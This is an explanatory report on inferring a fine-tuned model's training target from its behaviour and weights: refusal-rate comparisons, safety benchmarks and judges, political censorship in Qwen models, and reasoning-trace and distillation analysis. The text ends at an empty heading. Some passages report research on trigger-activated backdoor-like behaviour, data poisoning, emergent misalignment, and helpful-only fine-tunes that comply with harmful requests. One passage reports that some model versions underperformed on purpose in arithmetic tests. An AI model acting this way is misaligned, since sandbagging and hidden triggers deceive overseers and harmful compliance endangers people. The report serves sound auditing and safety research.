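# Inferring what a fine-tuned language model was tuned toward from its behaviour and weights

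## What fine-tuning changes and what there is to infer

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model, usually on far less data than the original training used, to give it new knowledge, a new skill or a new manner of answering. Businesses fine-tune models for their own products, hobbyists do it to change a chatbot's character, and safety researchers do it to find out how harmful behaviour arises. People who receive a fine-tuned model often get no description of how it was trained. Researchers have therefore begun to infer the data and aims of the fine-tuning from the finished model's behaviour and internal numbers. Much of this work is model diffing, which means comparing two models, usually one from before the fine-tuning and one from after, to find how they differ.

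### From text predictor to assistant

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities, giving a token with logit zᵢ the probability exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), draws the next token from those probabilities, and repeats the process. Training adjusts the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine the logits. Between the input and the logits, each layer of the network produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token.

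Developers first train the network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result is a pretrained model (many papers say "base model"). It continues text, so it treats an instruction as a passage to complete instead of following it. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a small Mistral model.

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with example responses and adjusts the weights to make those responses more likely. For a prompt x and a response y, training minimises −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), the negative log probability of the response summed over its tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward may come from a second network trained to predict people's preferences, or from a fixed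 rule, such as one that checks whether a sum is right. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes these methods alongside direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a reward network. Many recent models also learn in post-training to write a reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working towards its answer.

Safety training also happens during fine-tuning. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) compared the pretrained and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, and several of the internal concepts they found only in the chat version concerned refusal. Some developers also make a helpful-only model, which does not refuse user requests on grounds of harm.

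Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, took about 47 days to pretrain and about nine to post-train. From one pretrained model they made a "Think" version that writes reasoning traces, an "Instruct" version that answers directly, and further variants by reinforcement learning alone. The boundary between the stages is blurred because the later pretraining data deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces, so a pretrained model can have some of an assistant's habits before post-training begins.

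Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model again. The starting model is the checkpoint from which a fine-tune begins, and it may be a pretrained model or a finished assistant that already refuses harmful requests. The weight difference, ΔW, is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the starting model's. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA needs fewer computing resources because it limits the change in each weight matrix to a low-rank matrix. For an m × n weight matrix, it sets ΔW = BA, where B is m × r, A is r × n and r is small. With a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers, while full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million. LoRA doesn't determine what the model is trained to do, so developers can use it with supervised training or reinforcement learning.

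### Why the weights come without the data

Publishing training data is riskier for a developer than publishing weights, which gives up little beyond control of the model. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) points out that text scraped from the internet can contain copyrighted and personal material, and that anyone can search an open dataset for it. Owners of proprietary data are unlikely to agree to its release. Companies also have a commercial motive to withhold details of how they curate data and train for safety, since, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes, these details would help competitors copy their methods.

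Disclosure of training data has become rarer as open models have spread. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In 2022, 79.3% of downloads went to models with disclosed and available training data; in 2025, 39% did. Over the same years, more intermediaries began to fine-tune, compress and repackage other people's models, which puts more steps between the original developer and the user. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, could link only 39,942 of 152,246 Hugging Face models, about 26%, to an identifiable training dataset, even when they counted datasets disclosed for the models each one was derived from.

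Pretraining is also poorly documented. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored model releases against 24 disclosure criteria. The 27 releases with open weights but little else met an average of 5.19 criteria, compared with 16.07 for the 14 open-source releases.

Some developers do publish their training data. Olmo 3 came with its data for every stage, and every dataset used to train *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Swiss model, is public. But users cannot confirm that the published data produced the published weights, because current large-scale training does not give the same weights twice and few organisations could afford to repeat it. Zingg and colleagues add that a few poisoned documents can plant a hidden behaviour and escape notice in a corpus too large to read. *OPEN-1B* (2026) addresses the problem of confirming the weights' origin with a small model whose every training operation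 outsiders can verify. For larger models, examining the finished weights remains a useful check on the developer's documentation.

### Topic, behaviour and intent

"What was this model trained for?" combines three questions: what the training data were about, which behaviours changed, and what the developer intended. The answers can differ widely, for example for a model trained on documents about cake baking.

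In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied a model fine-tuned on invented documents, scientific in tone, that presented false baking facts as true, including advice to bake at 450 degrees. In this method, called synthetic document fine-tuning, the documents describe a fact or behaviour but never demonstrate an assistant using it. Suppose someone receives the model without knowing how it was trained and notices that it also writes more formally on every subject than it did before fine-tuning.

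The data were about baking. The model's changed behaviours include repeating the false facts and, in this imagined case, writing formal prose. The developer wanted a model with known false beliefs for testing detection methods, and did not care about the formality, which came from the style of the documents. Someone who saw only the subject would guess that the model was meant to be a recipe assistant, and someone who saw only the style might guess a technical-writing tool, but neither would suspect that the facts were wrong.

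Some evidence suggests that the style of the training documents leaves its own trace in the model. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) examined a related model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments. They sorted the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely into groups. One group held baking and professional skill, another held code, and a third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, left over from the headings of the training documents. Minder and colleagues separated the topic from the specific false facts in their marking scheme. An investigator agent (a language model that questions and tests another model to find its hidden behaviours) earned 2 points out of 5 for naming the topic and had to give specific false facts to score higher.

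The mismatch was much greater for one model in the same study, which was trained only on sequences of numbers and afterwards showed a preference for cats. Behaviour can also fall short of the aim. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to bring up a chosen topic, such as American basketball, only when the user's message began with a particular code. Even when given the code, the models tended to bring up the topic less than intended.

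Intent is the hardest of the three to recover, and better tools won't fully solve the problem, because two developers with opposite motives can train the same starting model on the same data and end up with the same weights. An investigator can hope to infer the tuning target, meaning the behaviour, knowledge or style that the data or reward was meant to produce, but the reason for wanting it has to come from documents or people. Reinforcement learning makes even the target harder to reconstruct. The training prompts may be about mathematics while short answers earn more reward, and there may be no example of the desired response.

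### Added, retained, weakened or a side effect

A disposition is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way across a range of situations, such as declining to help with crimes or agreeing with whatever the user believes. If a fine-tuned model has a disposition, the tuning did one of four things: added it on purpose, left it as it was in the starting model, weakened it without removing it, or produced it as an unintended side effect. The best-known side effect is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task leads to broad harmful behaviour. For example, training on risky financial advice has produced broadly misaligned models.

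Testing only the fine-tuned model can't show whether fine-tuning retained, weakened or introduced a disposition. Suppose the model declines 80 of a fixed set of 100 harmful requests, a refusal rate of 80%. If its starting model also declined 80, the disposition looks retained. If the starting model declined 98, fine-tuning weakened it, and if the starting model declined five, most of the refusals are new. Harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests for which a model gives the requested help, has to be measured separately on both models, because a reply can be too vague or mistaken to count as either refusal or help.

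The starting model is the natural comparison because it shares everything with the tuned model except the fine-tuning, so a difference between the two has few other explanations. Comparing totals can still miss changes, since both models might decline 80 requests but not the same 80. A difference also need not mean that fine-tuning introduced a new behaviour. Dumas and colleagues suspect that pretrained models already show behaviours such as flattery, and that fine-tuning changes how often they appear and what triggers them. Nor does the comparison show whether a change was intended. New refusals could be the target of the tuning or a by-product, and a drop in refusals could be deliberate or accidental. Distinguishing intended changes from side effects takes further evidence about what the training was for.

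The comparison also needs to be with the model the assistant was fine-tuned from. If the assistant is compared with the original pretrained model instead, all its earlier safety training will look like part of the latest fine-tune. This may matter little when the goal is to find a narrow topic. Minder and colleagues tried the substitution on five sets of false facts in two models, and their investigator agent identified the training about as well as before. But the substitution would be useless for separating refusals the fine-tune added from those it retained. Sometimes the pretrained model isn't available either. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, a widely used Chinese model, has no released pretrained version.

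### What each level of access permits

Evaluators often distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but they don't define these terms consistently. Charnock and colleagues say a black-box evaluator might see the reasoning trace and helpful-only versions of the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts the trace under grey-box access, and puts helpful-only models and training data in a separate "outside-the-box" class. It is clearer to list what the investigator has, and whether the starting model is available in the same form.

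| Access | Fine-tuned model alone | With the starting model as well |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Refusals, style, any visible reasoning trace, the model's own account of itself | Change in each of these on identical prompts |
| Token probabilities | How close the model came to a different answer | Tokens that fine-tuning made likelier, even on unrelated text |
| Full weights | Activations, probes, tests with further training | Activation differences, frozen probes and ΔW |

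Chat access reveals a good deal of behaviour, but it has two weaknesses. First, the user may be talking to more than a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model from the system around it, which can include filters that block harmful requests, so a refusal on a website may have nothing to do with the weights. Second, ordinary questions miss behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. When Goel and colleagues asked their basketball-style models 20 random questions and had another language model guess the hidden topic from the answers, the guesses averaged 1.38 on a five-point scale.

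Token probabilities reveal unlikely answers that sampling would miss. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand will probably not appear in a hundred samples, but a single request is enough to read its logit if the provider returns it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return probabilities, and those cover only the top five to 20 tokens. Even these are sensitive enough to detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, though LoRA changes are harder to detect. A shift in the probabilities shows only that something changed, which could be the hardware or hidden instructions rather than the model's weights.

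With the full weights, an investigator can run the model without the provider's filters and examine its activations. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, such as whether a request is harmful. A frozen probe is fitted on the starting model and applied unchanged to the fine-tuned one, to test whether the property is still represented in the same way. Computing ΔW requires the weights of both models.

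### Testing on models with a known answer

A method's finding that a model was trained to flatter is hard to check when no one knows what the model was actually trained to do. Dumas and colleagues had this problem with ordinary chat models. Their techniques produced plausible findings, but they had no objective way to rank one technique above another. Goel and colleagues note that it is easier to make two models with a chosen difference than to explain an unknown difference between existing ones, so researchers make the pair first and then test whether a method can recover the difference.

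A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a known behaviour to test auditing methods, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology. Some are made by synthetic document fine-tuning, like the cake model. Others are made by transcript distillation, training on example conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour. Either way, the researchers know the starting model, the data and the target, so they can check what a method misses as well as what it finds. But model organisms are less realistic than the models auditors may face. Kocher and colleagues point out that an auditor in practice may face several unknown behaviours at once, some harmless and some deliberately concealed, while many organisms have a single planted trait. Minder and colleagues also found that narrow training makes that trait unusually easy to read.

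## Refusal rates compared with the starting model

Refusals are among the easiest behaviours to count. Most mistakes come from choosing unsuitable requests, mislabelling answers, or unknowingly testing the fine-tuned model and its starting model under different conditions.

### The measurement step by step

The investigator needs both harmful requests and harmless ones with similar wording. Without the look-alikes, it is hard to distinguish a model that has become more careful about danger from one that refuses anything containing an alarming word. Everyday requests, such as asking for a birthday poem, are a poor substitute because nearly every model answers them.

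Both models then answer every request under the same conditions, including the language, maximum length, system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation) and decoding settings, which determine how the model picks tokens from its probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it gives nearly the same answer each time. Sampling gives varied answers, so the investigator has to ask each question several times. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations.

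Next, each answer gets one of four labels defined in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). A refusal declines the request, a deflection lectures or offers a safe alternative without the requested help, a compliant answer provides that help, and an incoherent answer is broken text. The investigator reports the change in each label's rate separately for the harmful and harmless sets.

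### What the common prompt sets contain

HarmBench has 400 requests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks, covers 398 of them: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 that place the request in a longer scenario, and 100 that ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. Of the 298 requests not about copyright, 67 are about cybercrime, 65 about misinformation, 63 about illegal activities and 56 about chemical or biological harm, with smaller groups for harassment and general harm. Because copyright makes up a quarter of the set, fine-tuning a model only to refuse to reproduce copyrighted text could raise its HarmBench refusal rate by up to 25 points.

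*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a set of 313 forbidden requests, with at least 50 in each category of harm. The set includes only requests that the leading providers' latest models refused and that a person with internet access could answer within an hour, which makes answers easy to check. Because those models refused every request, a well-trained starting model will refuse nearly all of them too, so the set is good for detecting a loss of refusals but nearly useless for detecting added caution.

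*XSTest* (2023) is the usual test for whether fine-tuning has made a model more cautious. It has 250 safe questions in ten types and 200 unsafe ones made by changing a few words, such as "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". *aiXamine* (2025), a safety-testing platform that uses XSTest, describes some of the types: words that also have an unsafe meaning, violent verbs with an innocent object (killing weeds), and unsafe phrases in a safe context. Without the unsafe questions, a model that agreed to everything would get a perfect score. Every item is a single English sentence, so XSTest cannot detect caution that appears only in long conversations or other languages.

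All three sets are public, and a developer may have trained on them. A model could then refuse the published requests but answer them when they are reworded. Adding some newly written requests would help detect this.

### Matching phrases or using a judge

The easiest way to label answers is to search them for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". *HarmBench* (2024) recounts that AdvBench, an earlier set of harmful requests, used this kind of matching. Phrase matching wrongly counts an answer as a refusal if it apologises and then gives the instructions. It also wrongly counts gibberish, or a lecture without a stock phrase, as compliance.

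Fine-tuning makes these errors worse because it changes a model's wording. For example, an assistant trained to speak like a pirate might decline with "that be no business of mine". A phrase list written for the starting model will miss this, so the measured refusal rate will fall even if the model refuses just as often. Pan and Xu reduced the problem by having people read the models' outputs and pick out the phrases that marked a non-answer. They then combined those keywords with a 100-character length limit.

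A language-model judge reads the request and the answer together, so it can recognise a refusal in unfamiliar words. HarmBench uses a smaller classifier trained on GPT-4's output, which performs about as well as GPT-4. StrongREJECT's judge follows written instructions, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces. The judge decides whether the model explicitly refused, then rates how convincing and how specific the answer was, each from 1 to 5. These ratings separate usable help from answers that agree to the request but provide no help. The instructions tell the judge to choose the higher score when in doubt, which will make some vague answers look more harmful than they are.

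Judges disagree with each other too. Cao and colleagues used two, which agreed on whether an answer complied in 98.7% of cases after LoRA fine-tuning but 93.3% after full fine-tuning, and no human checked the labels. The pass rate also depends on the cut-off. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* averaged two judges' scores on a five-point scale and passed an answer only if both gave full marks. Under that rule the pass rate for HarmBench was 67%, and a looser rule could only raise it. An investigator should label a sample from both models by hand, because a judge that mislabels only the fine-tuned model's answers, owing to their style, will make the refusal rate appear to change when it hasn't.

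### A worked example

Suppose an investigator sends the same 300 harmful requests to a starting model and its fine-tuned version. The starting model refuses 279, deflects 12 and complies with nine. The fine-tuned model refuses 204, deflects 30, complies with 60 and gives six incoherent answers. The refusal rate has fallen by 25 points, from 93% to 68%, but harmful compliance has risen by only 17 points, from 3% to 20%. Increases in deflections and incoherent answers account for the other eight points.

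For a share p measured on n requests, the sampling variance is p(1 − p)/n. The standard error of the rise in compliance combines the two shares:

√(0.03 × 0.97/300 + 0.20 × 0.80/300) = √0.00063 ≈ 0.025

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, which is about 4.9 points here. The 17-point rise therefore has an interval of about 12 to 22 points.

This formula treats the two sets of answers as independent, although both models received the same requests. A paired calculation uses the requests on which the models differed. If the fine-tuned model complied with b requests that the starting model did not comply with, and the reverse happened on c requests, the standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. If the fine-tuned model still complies with all nine requests that the starting model complied with, b is 51 and c is 0, and the interval is 12.7 to 21.3 points.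 If it complies with none of the nine, b is 60 and c is 9, and the interval is 11.9 to 22.1 points. Pairing makes little difference here because the starting model complied so rarely.

The interval describes how much the result might have changed with a different 300 requests of the same kind. It treats the requests as independent random draws, although nobody chose the benchmark requests at random and some are near-copies of others. Asking each question ten times adds little information about how the result would vary with other requests, because the 3,000 answers still come from only 300 requests.

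Both models stay fixed throughout the calculation. Repeating the fine-tuning with the same data but a different random seed (which sets, for example, the order of the examples) would have produced a different model with its own compliance rate. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, harmful compliance differed between seeds by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. The interval of 12 to 22 points therefore supports the claim that this model complies more than its starting model, but testing whether the training data raise compliance by that much would take several training runs. This variation also makes the size of a fall in refusals a poor clue to which dataset caused it.

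### What the pattern across topics adds

The distribution of refusals across topics is a better clue. The table gives invented results for a starting model and three fine-tunes, each tested on 100 dangerous requests, 100 harmless requests that resemble them, and 100 political questions.

| Model | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless look-alikes refused | Political questions refused | Total out of 300 |
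|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 95 | 5 | 5 | 105 |
| Fine-tune A | 60 | 2 | 3 | 65 |
| Fine-tune B | 98 | 50 | 23 | 171 |
| Fine-tune C | 95 | 6 | 70 | 171 |

Fine-tune A refuses less in general than the starting model. Its developer might have wanted that, but training on ordinary, harmless instruction data can have the same effect, so the drop is weak evidence of intent. A drop only on cybercrime requests would be more informative, because it would suggest that the model was meant for security professionals.

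Fine-tunes B and C have the same overall refusal rate but were trained very differently. B declines half of the harmless look-alikes, while its refusals of dangerous requests barely changed because the starting model already declined almost all of them. Safety training on crude examples could produce this pattern if the model learned to react to words like "kill" regardless of context. C responds to dangerous requests as its starting model did, but it also declines political questions. General caution would have raised refusals on the look-alikes too, so C's data or reward probably targeted political questions specifically.

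Splitting the results by topic makes the estimates less precise. HarmBench has only 25 harassment requests, so each one changes the compliance rate by four percentage points, and a rate of 20% has a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 36%. An investigator who compares a dozen small topics will find some differences by chance, and should confirm any striking one with new requests on that topic.

Matched requests help show what triggers refusals. For *An Export We Don’t Want*, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked ten commercial models for satirical poems and protest flyers about different governments. The task was the same for each government, so a difference in refusals between countries is hard to attribute to a general tendency to refuse satire. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) compares political prompts with versions stripped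 of their political content. If a model refuses the stripped versions less often, the political content probably triggered the refusals.

### Political refusals in Qwen

Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, is a real case that resembles fine-tune C, and many companies fine-tune it for their own products. One recent test of Qwen used questions from Pan and Xu, who asked nine models other than Qwen 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked pages of Chinese-language Wikipedia and events censored on Chinese social media. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models BaiChuan and DeepSeek refused about 60% and 36% of the questions respectively, while GPT-4o refused none.

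The gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that weak technology or a general reluctance to answer doesn't fully explain the refusals. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't establish that Chinese regulation caused them. Pan declares shares in Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and Xu declares shares in Microsoft.

In October 2026 the company Interpretic AI put 113 sensitive questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese. The anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that a judge model marked 98 of the answers (86.7%) as censored, compared with four from Interpretic's own edited version of the model. Interpretic publishes that edited version, so it benefits from a large contrast. It did not name the judge or mention any human check, and the anoni.net community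 had found no independent replication by 1 November. The 86.7% is also not a refusal rate, because "censored" is a broader label than "refused".

Tests in 2025 by people who were not promoting a modified Qwen found a similar pattern. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* found that Qwen 2.5 refused requests sensitive in China but answered ones sensitive in France. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Qwen and DeepSeek refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about figures from elsewhere, although some of the responses counted as refusals were only statements that the model did not know the person.

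*China's Global AI Firewall* (China Media Project, 2025) reports that SpeechMap, a public research project, asked 50 China-sensitive questions in English, Chinese and Finnish and used an AI model to sort the answers into three categories. SpeechMap's results for Qwen3 showed the most thorough censorship in Chinese, some in English, and less consistent censorship in Finnish, according to a summary by the anoni.net community.

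The agreement between these tests is better evidence than any one percentage, and it makes a convincing case that released Qwen models handle Chinese politics differently from other subjects. But none of the tests compares a released model with its own pretrained version, so they can't show whether the behaviour came from post-training or was already present after pretraining on censored text.

Refusal rates also capture only part of a model's political tendency. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the evaluation company Vals AI, found that most recent Chinese models rarely refuse political questions and often endorse official positions instead. The exception was DeepSeek's latest model, which refused often. The German company Aleph Alpha got a similar result on 967 questions, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne*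 (2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of them, and only 17% to 41% of answers across six Chinese models were balanced. Aleph Alpha sells AI to governments as an alternative to foreign systems, so it has a commercial reason to stress the difference. An investigator therefore needs a separate label for political answers that comply but repeat an official line. Otherwise, a fine-tune that replaced refusals with propaganda would seem to have made the model more open.

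Models built on Qwen can inherit its restrictions even if their developers didn't train for them. In *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, Leybovich (2026) tested small models that other companies had made from Qwen to decide which requests an AI system should allow. On a 100-point scale, Perplexity's model rated requests about China 16 points more worthy of restriction than comparable requests about other places. OpenAI's equivalent showed almost no gap. Leybovich's company, Hirundo, publishes a patch for the problem. The scores are also a filter's ratings rather than refusals in conversation. Still, an investigator who didn't also test Qwen might conclude that Perplexity had trained this pattern into its model.

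### What moves the rate when the disposition has not changed

A system prompt can change a model's answers without any fine-tuning. Ozerov found that telling models they were deployed in the United States generally made their answers less favourable to China. Running Chinese models inside software for coding agents typically reduced refusals, and forcing yes-or-no answers sometimes changed the results substantially. If a company's product has a hidden system prompt and the investigator tests the starting model without one, the investigator will wrongly attribute the prompt's effect to fine-tuning.

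The language of the prompt also has large effects, and their direction varies. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked 17 models about Taiwan in Chinese and English, and 15 took measurably different positions in the two languages. BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* reports that a developer known as xlr8harder found Qwen 2.5 72B mostly complied with requests critical of the Chinese government in English but answered only about half in Chinese. But Willison (2024) quoted an analysis of the earlier Qwen 2 that found over 80% fewer refusals in Chinese than in English. Results in one language therefore can't be assumed to hold in another, even within one model family.

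Some models can answer either directly or after writing a reasoning trace. If this thinking mode is on for one model and off for the other, the comparison mixes the effect of the mode with the effect of the weights. A short length limit adds another error, because a long trace can reach the limit before the answer begins. Cao and colleagues switched thinking off in their Qwen3 models, capped answers at 128 tokens and made no claims about the behaviour of models that reason first.

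Decoding settings matter most for requests that the model is about equally likely to refuse or comply with. If the model has a 55% chance of starting a refusal and the alternative is a single compliant opening, greedy decoding will refuse every time, while sampling at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, will refuse about 55% of the time. A small drop from 55% to 45% would change the greedy result from always refusing to never refusing.

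Damaged output lowers a model's refusal rate without making it comply with harmful requests more often. Suppose the starting model from the worked example is damaged and gives gibberish in place of 30 refusals. Its refusal rate falls from 93% to 83%, while harmful compliance stays at 3%. Phrase matching would count those 30 answers as compliance.

When a service's filters block a request, the result sometimes looks different from a model's refusal. Slides from Censored Planet, an internet censorship research lab, show the chatbot Kimi returning a content-filter error and suggesting a change of topic. SpeechMap recorded many errors from the commercial Qwen-Max and took them as a sign of extra censorship by the service. Investigators should count such errors separately from refusals.

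Using the same settings for both models removes most of these problems, but fine-tuning can change how a model responds to the settings themselves. For example, a model tuned with a particular system prompt may refuse more or less often without it. Repeating the comparison with and without that prompt, in a second language, and with a second judge shows whether the gap between the models depends on one choice of settings.

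## Reasoning style as evidence of training

Two models can give the same answer to a request after writing very different reasoning. A refusal rate does not show these differences, such as whether a model that helped had first considered refusing.

### Counting features in a trace

A reasoning-style probe counts chosen features in the reasoning traces that a model writes in response to a fixed set of prompts. Unlike probes that read activations, it needs only text, with no classifier or access to the weights. As with refusal rates, the investigator tests the fine-tuned model and its starting model under the same settings, collecting several traces per prompt.

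| Feature | What to count | What a change might reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Rules cited | Mentions of a policy, guideline or constitution | Training on written rules |
| Safety deliberation | Sentences that weigh whether to help | Safety training, or training against refusals |
| Backtracking | Sentences that question or abandon an earlier step | Training on another model's traces, or reinforcement learning |
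| Length | Tokens before the answer begins | A reward for brevity, or short training examples |
| Stock phrases | Repeated openings and fixed wordings | The source of the training traces |

The prompts should give each feature a chance to appear. Harmful requests bring out deliberation about safety, hard mathematics brings out backtracking, and questions about the model's values bring out rules.

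Comparisons of counts also need to account for trace length. Suppose the starting model backtracks six times in a typical trace of 1,200 tokens, and the fine-tuned model three times in 300. The count halves, but the rate doubles from five to ten per thousand tokens. Both figures are worth reporting, because a developer who rewarded short traces could have produced this result without changing how the model checks its work.

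Stock phrases can also mislead when they come from the prompt used to generate the training data. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang had GPT-5-mini write example traces for an experiment described below, and told it to begin each one with "Okay". A model trained on those traces might pick up the habit, and an investigator might then mistake it for a mannerism of GPT-5-mini.

The method also requires the full reasoning trace. Wang (2026) notes in *TraceForge* that the strongest commercial models now return only an answer or a short summary of their reasoning. A summary may preserve the main steps but is poor evidence of style.

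### Two versions of Claude Haiku

In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026) trained two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, towards the same helpful-only character. They used the same written constitution describing that character for both versions.

The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train both versions on mathematics problems, examples of compliance with harmful requests, and conversations that questioned the assistant about parts of the constitution. Both versions then had reinforcement learning, in which a judge model scored how well their responses followed the constitution. Between these two stages, the researchers also trained one version on synthetic documents based on the constitution.

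The version trained without documents often cited the constitution in its reasoning, naming particular entries or writing "My constitution says I should be helpful." On harmful requests, its reasoning often included instructions to comply, such as "no safety deliberation needed". The version trained on documents almost never did either. Its reasoning kept to the task, and it acted in line with the constitution.

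The model that quoted the constitution had received less training on it than the other model, though someone who saw only the traces would probably guess the opposite. Citations are good evidence that the training included written rules, but their number doesn't measure how much training there was, and a model that never cites a rule may still have learned from many documents about it. The other model's extra documents are the obvious explanation for the difference, since the rest of the training was so similar. It is less clear why they had this effect. Perhaps the conversations taught the model to talk about its constitution, and the documents then weakened that habit.

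The remark about safety deliberation also suggests that the fine-tune started from a model with safety training and then pushed against that training. A model that had never learned to weigh the safety of a request would be unlikely to mention that it was not doing so. Running the same prompts on the original Haiku 4.5 would test this. If the original deliberates about safety on those requests, the fine-tuned model's remark probably replaced that deliberation.

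The traces are much weaker evidence of disposition. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that the version trained on documents had internalised the constitution, which fits with how rarely it expressed regret when asked about its harmful answers. But a model could also stop mentioning its rules without holding to them any more firmly. Both versions comply with harmful requests, so the investigator has to test them in situations where a firmly held character and a shallow one would lead to different behaviour. Mentioning the rules less did not guarantee better conduct, as the models trained on documents were more likely to underperform on purpose in some arithmetic tests. Khursheed and colleagues also describe the difference in style without giving counts, so it is hard to say how many traces an investigator would need to detect it.

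### Tracing sentences back to a teacher

Many smaller reasoning models learned to reason through distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model (the student) to reproduce reasoning traces from a larger one (the teacher). An unknown teacher might be identifiable by its style. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) replaces impressions of style with a calculation called provenance tracing, which compares how probable each sentence of a trace is under three models: the teacher, the distilled student, and the starting model (the student before distillation).

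The distilled student first answers a set of test questions. The investigator splits its responses into sentences and feeds them back through all three models, recording the probability each one gives to every token. The score for a sentence of n tokens is the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

p = exp((1/n) Σₖ log pₖ)

Averaging over a sentence keeps long sentences from scoring lower merely because they are long. It also allows comparison between models that split text into different tokens.

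Each sentence has three scores: T for the teacher, S for the starting model and D for the distilled student. A sentence is "shared" if all three scores are within a small threshold α of each other. Otherwise, it is a teacher sentence if T exceeds S by more than a second threshold β, a student sentence if S exceeds T by more than β, and a "boosted" sentence if T and S are close but D differs from both. These invented scores, with α at 0.1 and β at 0.15, show one sentence of each type.

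| Teacher (T) | Starting model (S) | Distilled student (D) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | Shared |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.85 | Teacher |
| 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.75 | Student |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.85 | Boosted |

The boundaries are partly a matter of judgement. Liu and colleagues set α at 0.1 after ten people had looked at charts of the probabilities and marked the differences that seemed negligible. For each model and test, they chose a β between 0.1 and 0.2 to separate the types as cleanly as possible. The starting model may also already give a teacher sentence a fairly high probability, as it did in the table's second row, so a teacher sentence need not be new to the student.

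Liu and colleagues applied the method to three public distilled models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. On average, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output. Teacher sentences were especially common near the start of a response, where the model analyses the question and plans its approach. The start of a response may therefore be the best place to look for a teacher's influence.

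Their results also make backtracking a weaker clue. Sentences that check earlier work or change direction already appeared among the student sentences and were more common among the boosted ones, so distillation had strengthened a behaviour the starting models already had. A rise in backtracking therefore suggests training on some kind of reasoning but gives little indication of whose reasoning it was.

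Provenance tracing can help identify a teacher, but the evidence is limited. Liu and colleagues took one student distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and ran the analysis twice, once with DeepSeek-R1 as the supposed teacher and once with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. With the wrong teacher, teacher sentences became the least common type and student sentences were relatively frequent. They conclude that the method can identify the true teacher "to some extent", but they report no accuracy rate to compare with the 50% expected from guessing between two candidates.

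The analysis also covered LIMO-v2, a model trained on traces from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. Correct answers were more strongly associated with teacher sentences from DeepSeek-R1 on the science questions, and slightly more strongly with those from QwQ on the mathematics questions. The proportion of training data from each teacher is unknown, so this result can't confirm that the method would recover it.

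An investigator needs the starting model and a list of candidate teachers, and all of these models must give token probabilities for supplied text. This excludes most commercial models. If the real teacher is not on the list, the best match may be a related model or one that writes similarly.

### When the reasoning disappears

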